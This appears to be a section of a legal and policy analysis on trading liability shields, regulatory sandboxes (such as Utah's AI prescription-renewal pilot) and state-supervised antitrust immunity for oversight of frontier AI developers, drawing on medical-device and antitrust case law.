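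Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, added that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Suppose a device saves 100 lives a year and kills five people, while a more cautious design would save 80 and kill one. The FDA would prefer the first design because it saves a net 95 lives a year rather than 79. A jury that hears only from the family of one of the five might find that design defective.

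### Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that Congress wrote the clause to bring state systems for regulating devices under the FDA's control. Some states had set up these systems while the federal government left devices alone, and California had required premarket approval from 1970. She found no sign that Congress also meant to end injury suits, although it knew about more than 500 pending over the Dalkon Shield. The law created no federal compensation to replace such suits, and she doubted that Congress would take away patients' only remedy without mentioning it.

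Her other main argument was a comparison with drugs. The FDA had reviewed new drugs since 1938, at least as rigorously as it later reviewed devices, and patients had continued to sue drug companies. Congress evidently did not think that approval and lawsuits were incompatible. A former chief lawyer at the FDA had described them as two separate layers of protection, because even a thorough review can miss a danger that appears only after years of use. The agency had since reversed its position and supported Medtronic.

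Ginsburg also thought manufacturers had enough protection without the clause. A company could still defeat a claim by showing that it conflicted with a specific FDA decision. In most states, it could also present its FDA approval to the jury as evidence of care. California gave audited AI developers roughly the same relief in 2026.

The majority replied that the text of the statute settled the matter, and that if Congress had wanted to treat devices like drugs, it would not have written a clause for devices alone. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted most of Ginsburg's account of the history but voted with the majority because he thought the word "requirement" covered these claims anyway. He pointed out that nothing in the record showed that Congress believed lawsuits had held back new devices, and in his view it gave the industry very valuable relief without realizing it.

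The same could happen with AI. A court following *Riegel* might treat the duty of care as one of the "obligations" that the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing, and dismiss a plaintiff's claim that a careful developer would have commissioned a deeper audit. Any AI bill that preempts state law should therefore state whether injury claims survive.

### Suing over a broken federal rule

Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement. Courts call these "parallel" claims, because the state is enforcing the same duty as the FDA. If the FDA approved a catheter with walls of a certain thickness and the factory made them thinner, an injured patient could seek damages. The Riegels argued that theirs was a parallel claim, but too late for the Court to consider it.

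Litigation over another Medtronic product, the Sprint Fidelis lead, shows how hard these claims are to bring. The FDA approved the lead, which connected a defibrillator to the heart, in 2004 as a supplement to a 1993 approval for an earlier lead. Doctors in Minneapolis then found that it was more likely to fracture than other leads, and Medtronic recalled it in October 2007. About 235,000 people had one, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010), and the fault caused at least 13 deaths, four of them from surgery to remove the lead. One patient said her defibrillator had shocked her 54 times.

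Thousands of patients sued, and in January 2009 a federal judge dismissed the cases that had been combined before him. The appeal, the Eighth Circuit's *In re Medtronic* (2010), failed claim by claim:

- The patients said Medtronic should have given stronger warnings. The FDA had approved the existing ones, and a state could not demand more, even if federal rules allowed the company to add them.
- They said it had kept selling the old lead after the FDA approved an improved version in July 2007. The FDA had not forbidden this.
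- They said it had reported failures to the FDA late. Only the federal government can enforce that duty.
- They said the welding was unreliable. They accepted that the FDA had probably approved the welding method, and could not name a specific manufacturing requirement that Medtronic had broken.

Those requirements were in the confidential approval file. The patients had requested it under freedom of information law and received a heavily redacted copy. Judge Michael Melloy, dissenting in part, objected that they could not be expected to identify a breach of specifications they were not allowed to read. The majority said this argument would have had considerable force if one badly made lead had injured one patient. But these patients claimed that every lead was defective, which amounted to attacking the FDA's decision to approve the device.

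The day before the appeal court ruled, Medtronic (2010) announced that it would pay patients $268 million to settle the American claims, without admitting liability. Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits* reported 8,100 plaintiffs, so the average payment was about $33,000 before legal fees. One of the patients' law firms, Zimmerman Reed (2010), called the deal unusual because state and federal courts had already dismissed the cases. Medtronic presumably paid to remove the risk of losing on appeal. After the ruling, patients who sue over a similar device in the states the appeal court covers will have much less bargaining power.

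An AI law that preserved only parallel claims could have the same weakness. If an auditor's standards and findings stayed confidential, someone injured by a model could not tell whether the developer had broken the standards. The law could solve this by letting a judge order disclosure to the claimant's lawyers before deciding whether to dismiss the case.

### Drugs: full review without the shield

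In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for drugs. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000 and was injected with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about the danger of the drug entering an artery, but not that injecting it directly was riskier than giving it through a drip. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, which was reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic.

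The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before seeking approval. Wyeth, the drug's manufacturer, could therefore have obeyed both the FDA and Vermont law. The case also supports Ginsburg's point about what regulators miss. At least 20 similar amputations had been reported since the 1960s, yet the trial court found that the FDA had given the question "no more than passing attention".

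| Product | Federal review before sale | State injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared device (*Lohr*) | Comparison with an older device, about 20 hours | Mostly survive |
| Approved device (*Riegel*) | Examination of safety and effectiveness, about 1,200 hours | Barred, unless the manufacturer broke a federal requirement |
| Prescription drug (*Wyeth*) | Examination at least as rigorous as for an approved device | Claims over poor warnings survive, and the jury can consider the approval |

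### Matching relief to the depth of review

*Lohr* and *Riegel* suggest that an AI developer should get protection only on questions that a regulator has examined and decided. An audit that checks whether a company follows its own safety framework is closer to a clearance, and should count as evidence at most. Review by a regulator that examined a particular model and could block its sale might justify stronger protection, but only for the dangers examined. If the regulator tested only whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should remain liable for cyberattacks.

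*Wyeth* is a reason to doubt that the shield is necessary. Drug companies accepted a demanding review for decades while patients could still sue them, because they could not sell a drug without it. As with nuclear plants, the government got its information by controlling permission to operate. Device makers also made little use of the deeper review when they had an alternative. In 1990, about 80% of new Class III devices still came to market through clearance. This is weak evidence about the appeal of immunity, since the Court did not confirm the protection until 2008, but it suggests that most companies will choose an easier route if one is available.

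### Approval for AI models

Of the AI proposals, the March 2025 text of California's SB 813 was closest to *Riegel*, with private certifiers in the FDA's place, but it gave developers broader relief than device makers get. A device maker that skipped a required test could face a parallel claim if the untested fault injured someone. Under SB 813, a developer that skipped a test required by its certificate would have kept its defence against a claim for such an injury, as long as the certificate was still in force and the developer had not intended harm.

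Federal AI proposals have tended to separate premarket approval from preemption, which medical device law combines. The FRONTIER Act contains preemption but would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is closer to an approval system because it would ban non-compliant deployment.

One objection to requiring approval for AI models is that they change far more often than catheters. Device law partly addresses this problem. Manufacturers can apply to supplement an existing approval, and at the time of *Lohr* they could make certain changes that improved safety before the FDA had approved them. An AI regulator could similarly let developers tighten safeguards immediately and require approval only for changes that made a model more capable or gave it more freedom to act.

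Staff costs need not be prohibitive either. If a developer made one major update a month and each took 1,200 hours to review, the work would occupy about eight people full time. Delay is a more serious problem. Ten reviewers would need three weeks for each update, so a model updated monthly would have a version in review most of the time. The developer would therefore want to describe its updates as minor, and the regulator would need access to the model to check whether they were.

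An AI regulator would also have more trouble defining what it was approving. The FDA judges a device under the conditions on its label, but a general-purpose model has far more uses than a catheter, and its dangers depend on the tools and permissions each customer gives it. Auditors cannot yet reach the highest levels of assurance about AI developers. A regulator could spend 1,200 hours reviewing a model and still not know enough to justify taking away injured people's claims.

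Premarket approval also comes too late for models that a company uses internally before selling them. Device law partly covers the equivalent stage, because a manufacturer needs a special exemption, with FDA oversight, to distribute an experimental device that has not been through either route. A comparable rule for AI would require approval at the start of internal deployment. This would give the regulator access before any sale, and developers would have to seek approval whether or not it came with a liability shield.

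## Regulatory sandboxes: rule waivers in return for data

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator suspends or softens certain rules for a limited time and the company reports how its product performs. Premarket approval requires a company to show that its product is safe before anyone can buy it, whereas a sandbox lets the company collect some of that evidence while real customers use the product.

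### From application to exit

Utah set up an office to run such trials for AI in 2024. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which lawmakers amended in 2026, a company applies for a "regulatory mitigation agreement". It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rules, and that it can monitor those risks. The trial must also be small and short enough for the danger involved. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the terms, and the head of the agency that enforces the rule must agree to them.

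The agreement states which rules the company can set aside, who may use the product, what safeguards the product needs and what the company must tell customers. All other laws still apply. The office must regularly audit the company's use of AI. A trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, to three years at most. By then the company needs either a change in the law or a product that complies with existing law. Every November the office reports its findings to a legislative committee and recommends new laws.

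A company that only wants to know how an unclear law applies to it can instead ask for a "joint interpretation agreement." This is a smaller concession, because it gives the company certainty without formally waiving any rules.

### Utah's prescription trial

Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions. Its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but both sides signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its software renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the renewals.

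The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A doctor must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Every month the company must tell the office how many requests the software approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also send a random sample of cases and report any harm it learns of.

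Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the office. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for patients' injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A court might have to decide whether to judge the software by the standard for doctors or the one for products.

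A state can relax only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene. Part of Doctronic's relief therefore came from a federal agency that is not a party to the agreement and received nothing under it.

The pilot began in January 2026. After about three months, the office said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

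In May the state published results for the first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the software would have recommended about 720 for renewal and referred 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information on the other 65. They thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. It also reports a higher figure of 97% for recommended renewals that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. The second doctor apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. The office has since started an independent review.

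The absence of serious incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate of serious harm were 1.2%, a trial of 250 patients would still have about a one in twenty chance of recording none. At 100,000 patients a year, that rate would mean 1,200 people seriously harmed. And because a doctor checked every renewal, the early record doesn't show how the software performs alone.

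Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in this first phase. The 12 months had started when the parties signed, so most of the unsupervised use the state wanted to study could happen only with an extension.

### Texas, the European Union and Congress

Texas has had a sandbox under its Responsible AI Governance Act since January 2026. According to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), participating companies can test an AI system without a state licence or registration for up to 36 months, or longer if the state finds good reason to extend the test. They send quarterly reports on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what consumers think of it. The attorney general cannot pursue them for breaking a waived rule during the test, but the Act's own bans on certain harmful uses of AI still apply.

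The European scheme mainly offers protection from fines. EP Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the EU's definition, under which companies can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system according to an agreed plan while a regulator supervises. Article 57 of the EU AI Act exempts participants from administrative fines if they keep to the plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. At the end, the regulator writes a report that the company can use to help show that its system complies with the Act.

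This design gives a company a reason to be open, since it cannot get guidance on a problem it has hidden. But the regulator has to be able to give good guidance. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three difficulties for member states: building enough capacity, coordinating with one another and making the schemes attractive to companies.

Article 57 originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a few days before that date, changed the rules on sandboxes. The European Commission's page for Article 58, which covers how sandboxes operate, still showed the old text after the change, so applicants may face months of uncertainty. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, companies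 have less reason to join a sandbox, because protection from fines for breaching those duties is worth little.

US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reports that the bill would let AI developers apply for waivers of federal regulations through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Applicants would have to describe foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them. Participants would have to report harm within 72 hours and tell the public that they were in the programme.

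The waiver could last ten years, longer than most AI products have existed, so it could in practice be permanent. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, the bill's deadlines are as short as 90 days, which leaves officials little time to study an unfamiliar system. The bill went to a Senate committee the day Cruz introduced it and had not advanced by May 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

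| Scheme | Rules relaxed | Time limit | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Named state rules, such as medical licensing | 12 months, with two extensions | Monthly reports and sampled cases (Doctronic), plus audits |
| Texas | State licensing, registration and other waived rules | 36 months, with possible extension | Quarterly reports |
| EU | Fines for breaches of the AI Act | Set in the agreed plan | Supervision of development and testing |
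| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten | A risk description and reports of harm |

Regulators would probably learn most in the EU, if they have enough skilled staff, because they can watch a system being built as well as used. Utah's office receives detailed figures under its contract, but the company produces most of them. The proposed federal scheme would require the least information. Regulators would hear mainly about harm, so they could not tell how often the product worked or how many failures nobody noticed.

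A waiver can also affect lawsuits without mentioning them. If patients can sue only when a federal rule is broken, as with FDA-approved devices, a sandbox that suspends the rule could also end their claims, unless the law creating the sandbox prevents this.

### Protections lost and knowledge gained

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the request, arguing that renewing a prescription is a medical judgement because the patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also warned that busy doctors might approve the software's recommendations without properly checking them, and that a temporary trial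 could make AI prescribing normal before there was independent evidence that it was safe.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials called it a controlled test that would give the legislature data, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a doctor was reviewing every renewal and the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The office later formed a joint working group with the board.

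Officials are right that patients lose little while a doctor approves every renewal. But for the same reason, the state needs to waive little to learn from that phase. The waiver matters once the software starts to act alone, when patients face the most risk and regulators get information they cannot get any other way. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much evidence the state should have before it lets the trial move to that stage.

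Some of that evidence would be cheap to collect. Doctors who do not work for Doctronic could review the cases. The office could also mix in old cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. This would test Public Citizen's worry about careless approval, which matters because a 91% agreement rate is reassuring only if doctors are checking carefully.

The trial has already led officials to examine questions they might otherwise have left alone. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health records before renewing a prescription, and compared this with the information doctors usually have when they renew one.

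However, the state expanded its testing before it had the full results. In October it added three pilots, one of which lets AI issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions. Acne may be a sensible place to start, but Public Citizen can fairly point out that the state is loosening its limits faster than it is gathering evidence.

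### Evidence from financial sandboxes

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* supports the SANDBOX Act partly by noting that more than fifty countries have sandboxes for financial services. The best evidence on these comes from the United Kingdom, which started the first one. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used differences in when firms entered to estimate the effect of joining. Firms raised 15% more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive, and they filed more patents.

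A firm that would have raised £1 million would therefore raise about £1.15 million, and one with a 20% chance of finding investors would have about a 30% chance. This may be partly because investors treat admission as a sign of quality, since a regulator has looked at the firm. The regulator may also have picked firms that were about to do well anyway. Comparing firms that entered at different times reduces this problem, but does not remove it if the regulator admitted the most promising firms first.

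These results do not measure safety or show whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. A firm can attract investors and survive while selling a product that harms its customers, and the study's headline outcomes do not include complaints, losses or fraud. EP Think Tank reports that the World Bank's study of the same industry found sandboxes can help regulators make policy. The World Bank also warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

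The funding effect may not carry over to AI either. Utah states that an agreement is not an endorsement, and Doctronic cannot mention its agreement in advertising without permission. These limits protect consumers from being misled, but they also remove some of what made the British sandbox valuable to firms. The leading AI developers, unlike financial start-ups, also do not need a regulator's help to find investors.

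### Frontier developers and unreleased models

The companies known to have joined Utah's scheme are much more specialised than frontier developers. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* names ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, adds Legion, Nolla and August AI. A frontier developer could join a scheme in Texas or an EU country, but it would have little to gain, because these schemes waive rules on particular uses of AI and leave developers exposed to most lawsuits over harm.

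None of the four schemes requires a developer to show the regulator an unreleased general-purpose model. Utah's audits cover how a participant applies AI. If the participant built its product on another company's model, the office would learn about the product but very little about the underlying model. The EU's scheme comes closest because its definition includes training and testing before a system goes on sale. A regulator could in principle see a frontier system then, but only if the developer volunteered.

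To attract such a developer, a sandbox would have to waive a rule that hinders building or using a model internally. American law has very few such rules, so a state would have to regulate internal models before it could offer to relax the rules in exchange for inspecting the models.

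## Antitrust immunity for joint safety measures under state supervision

Antitrust law lets any company slow its own training, but if rival AI developers agree to slow down together, the government or their customers can sue them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down jointly. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations between labs, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Antitrust immunity is therefore another kind of relief that governments could trade for oversight. A state may be able to grant immunity from federal antitrust law, provided its officials closely supervise what the companies do.

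### Why a safety pact could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. A court could therefore find it illegal without considering whether it improved safety.

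Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety defence from AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers, but companies can't count on that.

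The antitrust risk depends on what the labs promise one another. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other labs pause work on similar models. Sharing technical findings carries less risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accepted properly designed sharing of cyber threat information.

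| What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs share technical facts about attacks and weaknesses | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test can hold back another lab's model |
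| Labs promise one another to delay releases or slow training | High, because a court may call it a per se illegal limit on output |

The pause agreements most likely to work also carry the most antitrust risk. Labs will trust a pause only if everyone commits to it, someone checks compliance, and cheating has consequences. Each of these features helps a claimant prove that an agreement exists.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat such a pact. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a wider legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any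 delay as a side effect.

Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that companies working together may agree not to improve their products. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. A shared AI testing standard could create the same problem if the labs agreed to run only the tests in it.

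Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies reached their agreement largely in public on 12 September, when leaders of the other three endorsed Amodei's proposals. This evidence looks weak, since praising an essay doesn't commit a company to a delay. But successful antitrust claimants recover three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value during a three-month delay, their losses would total $120 million and the labs would owe $360 million.

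### How a state can lift a federal ban

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. This power comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California had kept part of its raisin crop off the market to raise prices, which would normally have been illegal if growers had arranged it privately. The Supreme Court allowed the scheme because the state had imposed it as an act of government, and Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private conduct. Over 90% of the raisins went to buyers outside California, which supports the idea that one state could authorise a pact affecting AI users everywhere.

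The Court also held, as *Development of the Doctrine* recounts, that a state cannot confer immunity merely by authorising companies to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court turned this into a two-part test. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise the private companies that carry it out. California failed the second part. It made wine producers set resale prices and penalised wholesalers who undercut them, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable.

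In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers had jointly set their fees and filed them with state regulators, and the fees took effect unless officials objected. Officials at most checked the arithmetic, and one Wisconsin filing stayed in force for seven years before the insurers supplied information the state had requested. The Court refused immunity because the regulators had not properly used their power to object.

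*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state board on which six of the eight members were practising dentists. The board had sent dozens of letters telling people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold for less than dentists did. North Carolina law made the board a state agency, but the Court held that it still needed state supervision to be immune from antitrust law. Safvati explains in *Public-Private Divide in Parker State-Action Immunity* that the ruling applies to any licensing board that active market participants control.

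The 2015 ruling also requires the supervisor to review the substance of the companies' decision, not just whether they followed the right procedure, and to have the power to veto or change it. The state must actually make a decision, because the possibility of review is not enough. The supervisor cannot be an active participant in the market. FTC staff later advised states to gather the relevant facts and put their reasons in writing.

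It remains unclear how much review is enough. Volokh writes in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State* (2020) that the effect of the 2015 ruling depends largely on what counts as active supervision. The American Antitrust Institute (2018) notes that this varies with the facts of each case, so states cannot be sure in advance. It adds that the merits of a state's regulation do not affect immunity. A badly supervised AI safety agreement would therefore get no immunity even if it prevented a disaster.

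### One testing pact, supervised five ways

Suppose four labs agree on a common set of safety tests for models with strong hacking abilities. A lab must delay releasing a model that fails by up to 90 days, and the other labs hold back similar models during that time. The state passes a law declaring that it wants labs to coordinate testing and delays even if this somewhat reduces competition. That should satisfy the first part of the *Midcal* test. The second part depends on what officials then do.

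| The state's role | Active supervision? |
|---|---|
| It declares the pact lawful and does nothing more. | No. *Parker* rules this out. |
| The labs file their tests, which take effect after 30 days unless an agency objects. A clerk checks that the file is complete. | No. This repeats the failure in *Ticor*. |
| A state board reviews every delay, but lab employees hold three of its five seats. | No. The board needs a supervisor of its own. |
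| An independent agency approves the tests after a hearing, then leaves each delay to the labs. | Probably for the tests, but not for the delays. |
| The agency approves or rewrites the tests. It also confirms, shortens or cancels each delay in a written decision. | Probably yes. |

Under the fourth arrangement, the labs would still make the decisions that hurt customers, even though the arrangement looks responsible. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court refused immunity to Oregon doctors who had tried to end a rival surgeon's hospital privileges, because no state official could review and overturn that particular decision.

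The fifth arrangement requires the agency to decide quickly. If the labs stop work on Monday and the agency rules three weeks later, a claimant could argue that nobody was supervising them in the meantime. An official could address this by ordering a short provisional delay on the first day. The staffing is manageable if delays are rare. If each lab submitted a model every month and one in eight failed, the agency would review six delays a year. At 1,200 hours each, the time the FDA once spent on a premarket approval, the reviews would occupy about four people full time. The reviewers would need to understand frontier models but not work for a company that makes them, and few such people exist.

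Even with good supervision, another state's attorney general might still sue under that state's own antitrust statute, because the doctrine gives immunity only from federal antitrust law. A city also could not run the scheme alone. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity* reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Seattle's attempt to exempt a local scheme, partly because the state itself must supervise participating private companies.

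On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged the labs to negotiate a slowdown that outside bodies could verify. No state had yet authorised a slowdown. The statement is not a law and does not provide for state supervision, so a lab that acted on it would have had no antitrust immunity.

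### Standards written with industry engineers

A state that relies on private verification bodies faces a similar problem, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. If IVOs under California's SB 813 adopted standards drafted by working groups of lab engineers, a court could view this as competitors jointly deciding which models may be sold. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it.

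Companies have used private standard-setting to exclude competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal to allow it failed, 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.

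SB 813 would not supply the state supervision needed for antitrust immunity. California's agency will set criteria for designating auditors, but the law does not clearly require it to review the standards those auditors apply. This may matter little for now, since a lab that chooses on its own to follow a standard has made no agreement with its rivals. The antitrust risk would begin if labs promised one another not to release models that failed the standard. Officials could then reduce that risk by examining each standard, changing it where necessary and adopting it in the state's name, and lab engineers could still give evidence during that review.

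California's November proposal would mostly avoid the antitrust problem without needing to grant immunity, because the state would set baseline standards itself and require companies to meet them. Felstead observes that a company obeying a binding legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors.

### Federal routes

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President arrange voluntary agreements among companies when conditions may threaten national defence. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Participants get a defence in antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement, and federal officials oversee their meetings. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Slowing AI to prevent attacks on power grids might count as national defence, but an agreement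 requires a willing President, and Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is easier to use but protects less. It requires courts to judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days, it also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the subscribers' example would be $120 million instead of $360 million. But it generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the members' own separate research, so it would suit a jointly run testing laboratory much better than a promise to slow training.

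Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. But such a letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing. General guidance wouldn't stop them either, and there is little of it. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026.

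A new statute could create an antitrust exemption that binds everyone. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would exempt companies from antitrust law when, to reduce serious AI security risks, they share information or assistance or agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They could then start the delay at once, without approval or inspection.

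If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the pact if they failed to prove this, or if the pact was likely to increase the danger overall. The bill expressly denies protection for price-fixing and dividing up markets only in its rules on sharing information, so customers would have to rely on the purpose test to challenge joint delays.

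*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging," meaning that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it.

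David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, since they lead the market. He warned that demanding their preferred rules in return would look like blackmail (post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). His argument is strongest for a short delay when both companies are well ahead. A longer delay might let a less careful rival overtake them, which is the problem a joint pause is meant to solve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that his company doesn't need to wait for an exemption to start working on reassuring the public.

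In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, objects to the bargain itself. She argues that an exemption would let the companies police themselves, as Meta began doing around 2018, in her view to head off government scrutiny. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her objection applies more to the Senate bill than to a pact whose decisions state officials review one by one.

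### What the supervisor would see

The active supervision requirement is meant to protect competition, so a court would ask whether officials had examined the restriction, not whether they understood everything the labs were building. In the testing example, an agency reviewing a delay would need the failed model's results and enough access to decide whether the delay was justified. It would learn much less about models that passed, and nothing about developers outside the pact or models that a lab used internally without submitting them for the tests.

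Officials would learn more from a pact on training. Amodei suggested that labs might coordinate limits on computing power, on the design of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. To supervise such limits properly, officials would need to know which runs were under way, including runs for models that might never be sold. A state could also make access to internal systems a condition of approving any pact, and reserve the right to cancel its approval if a lab refused.

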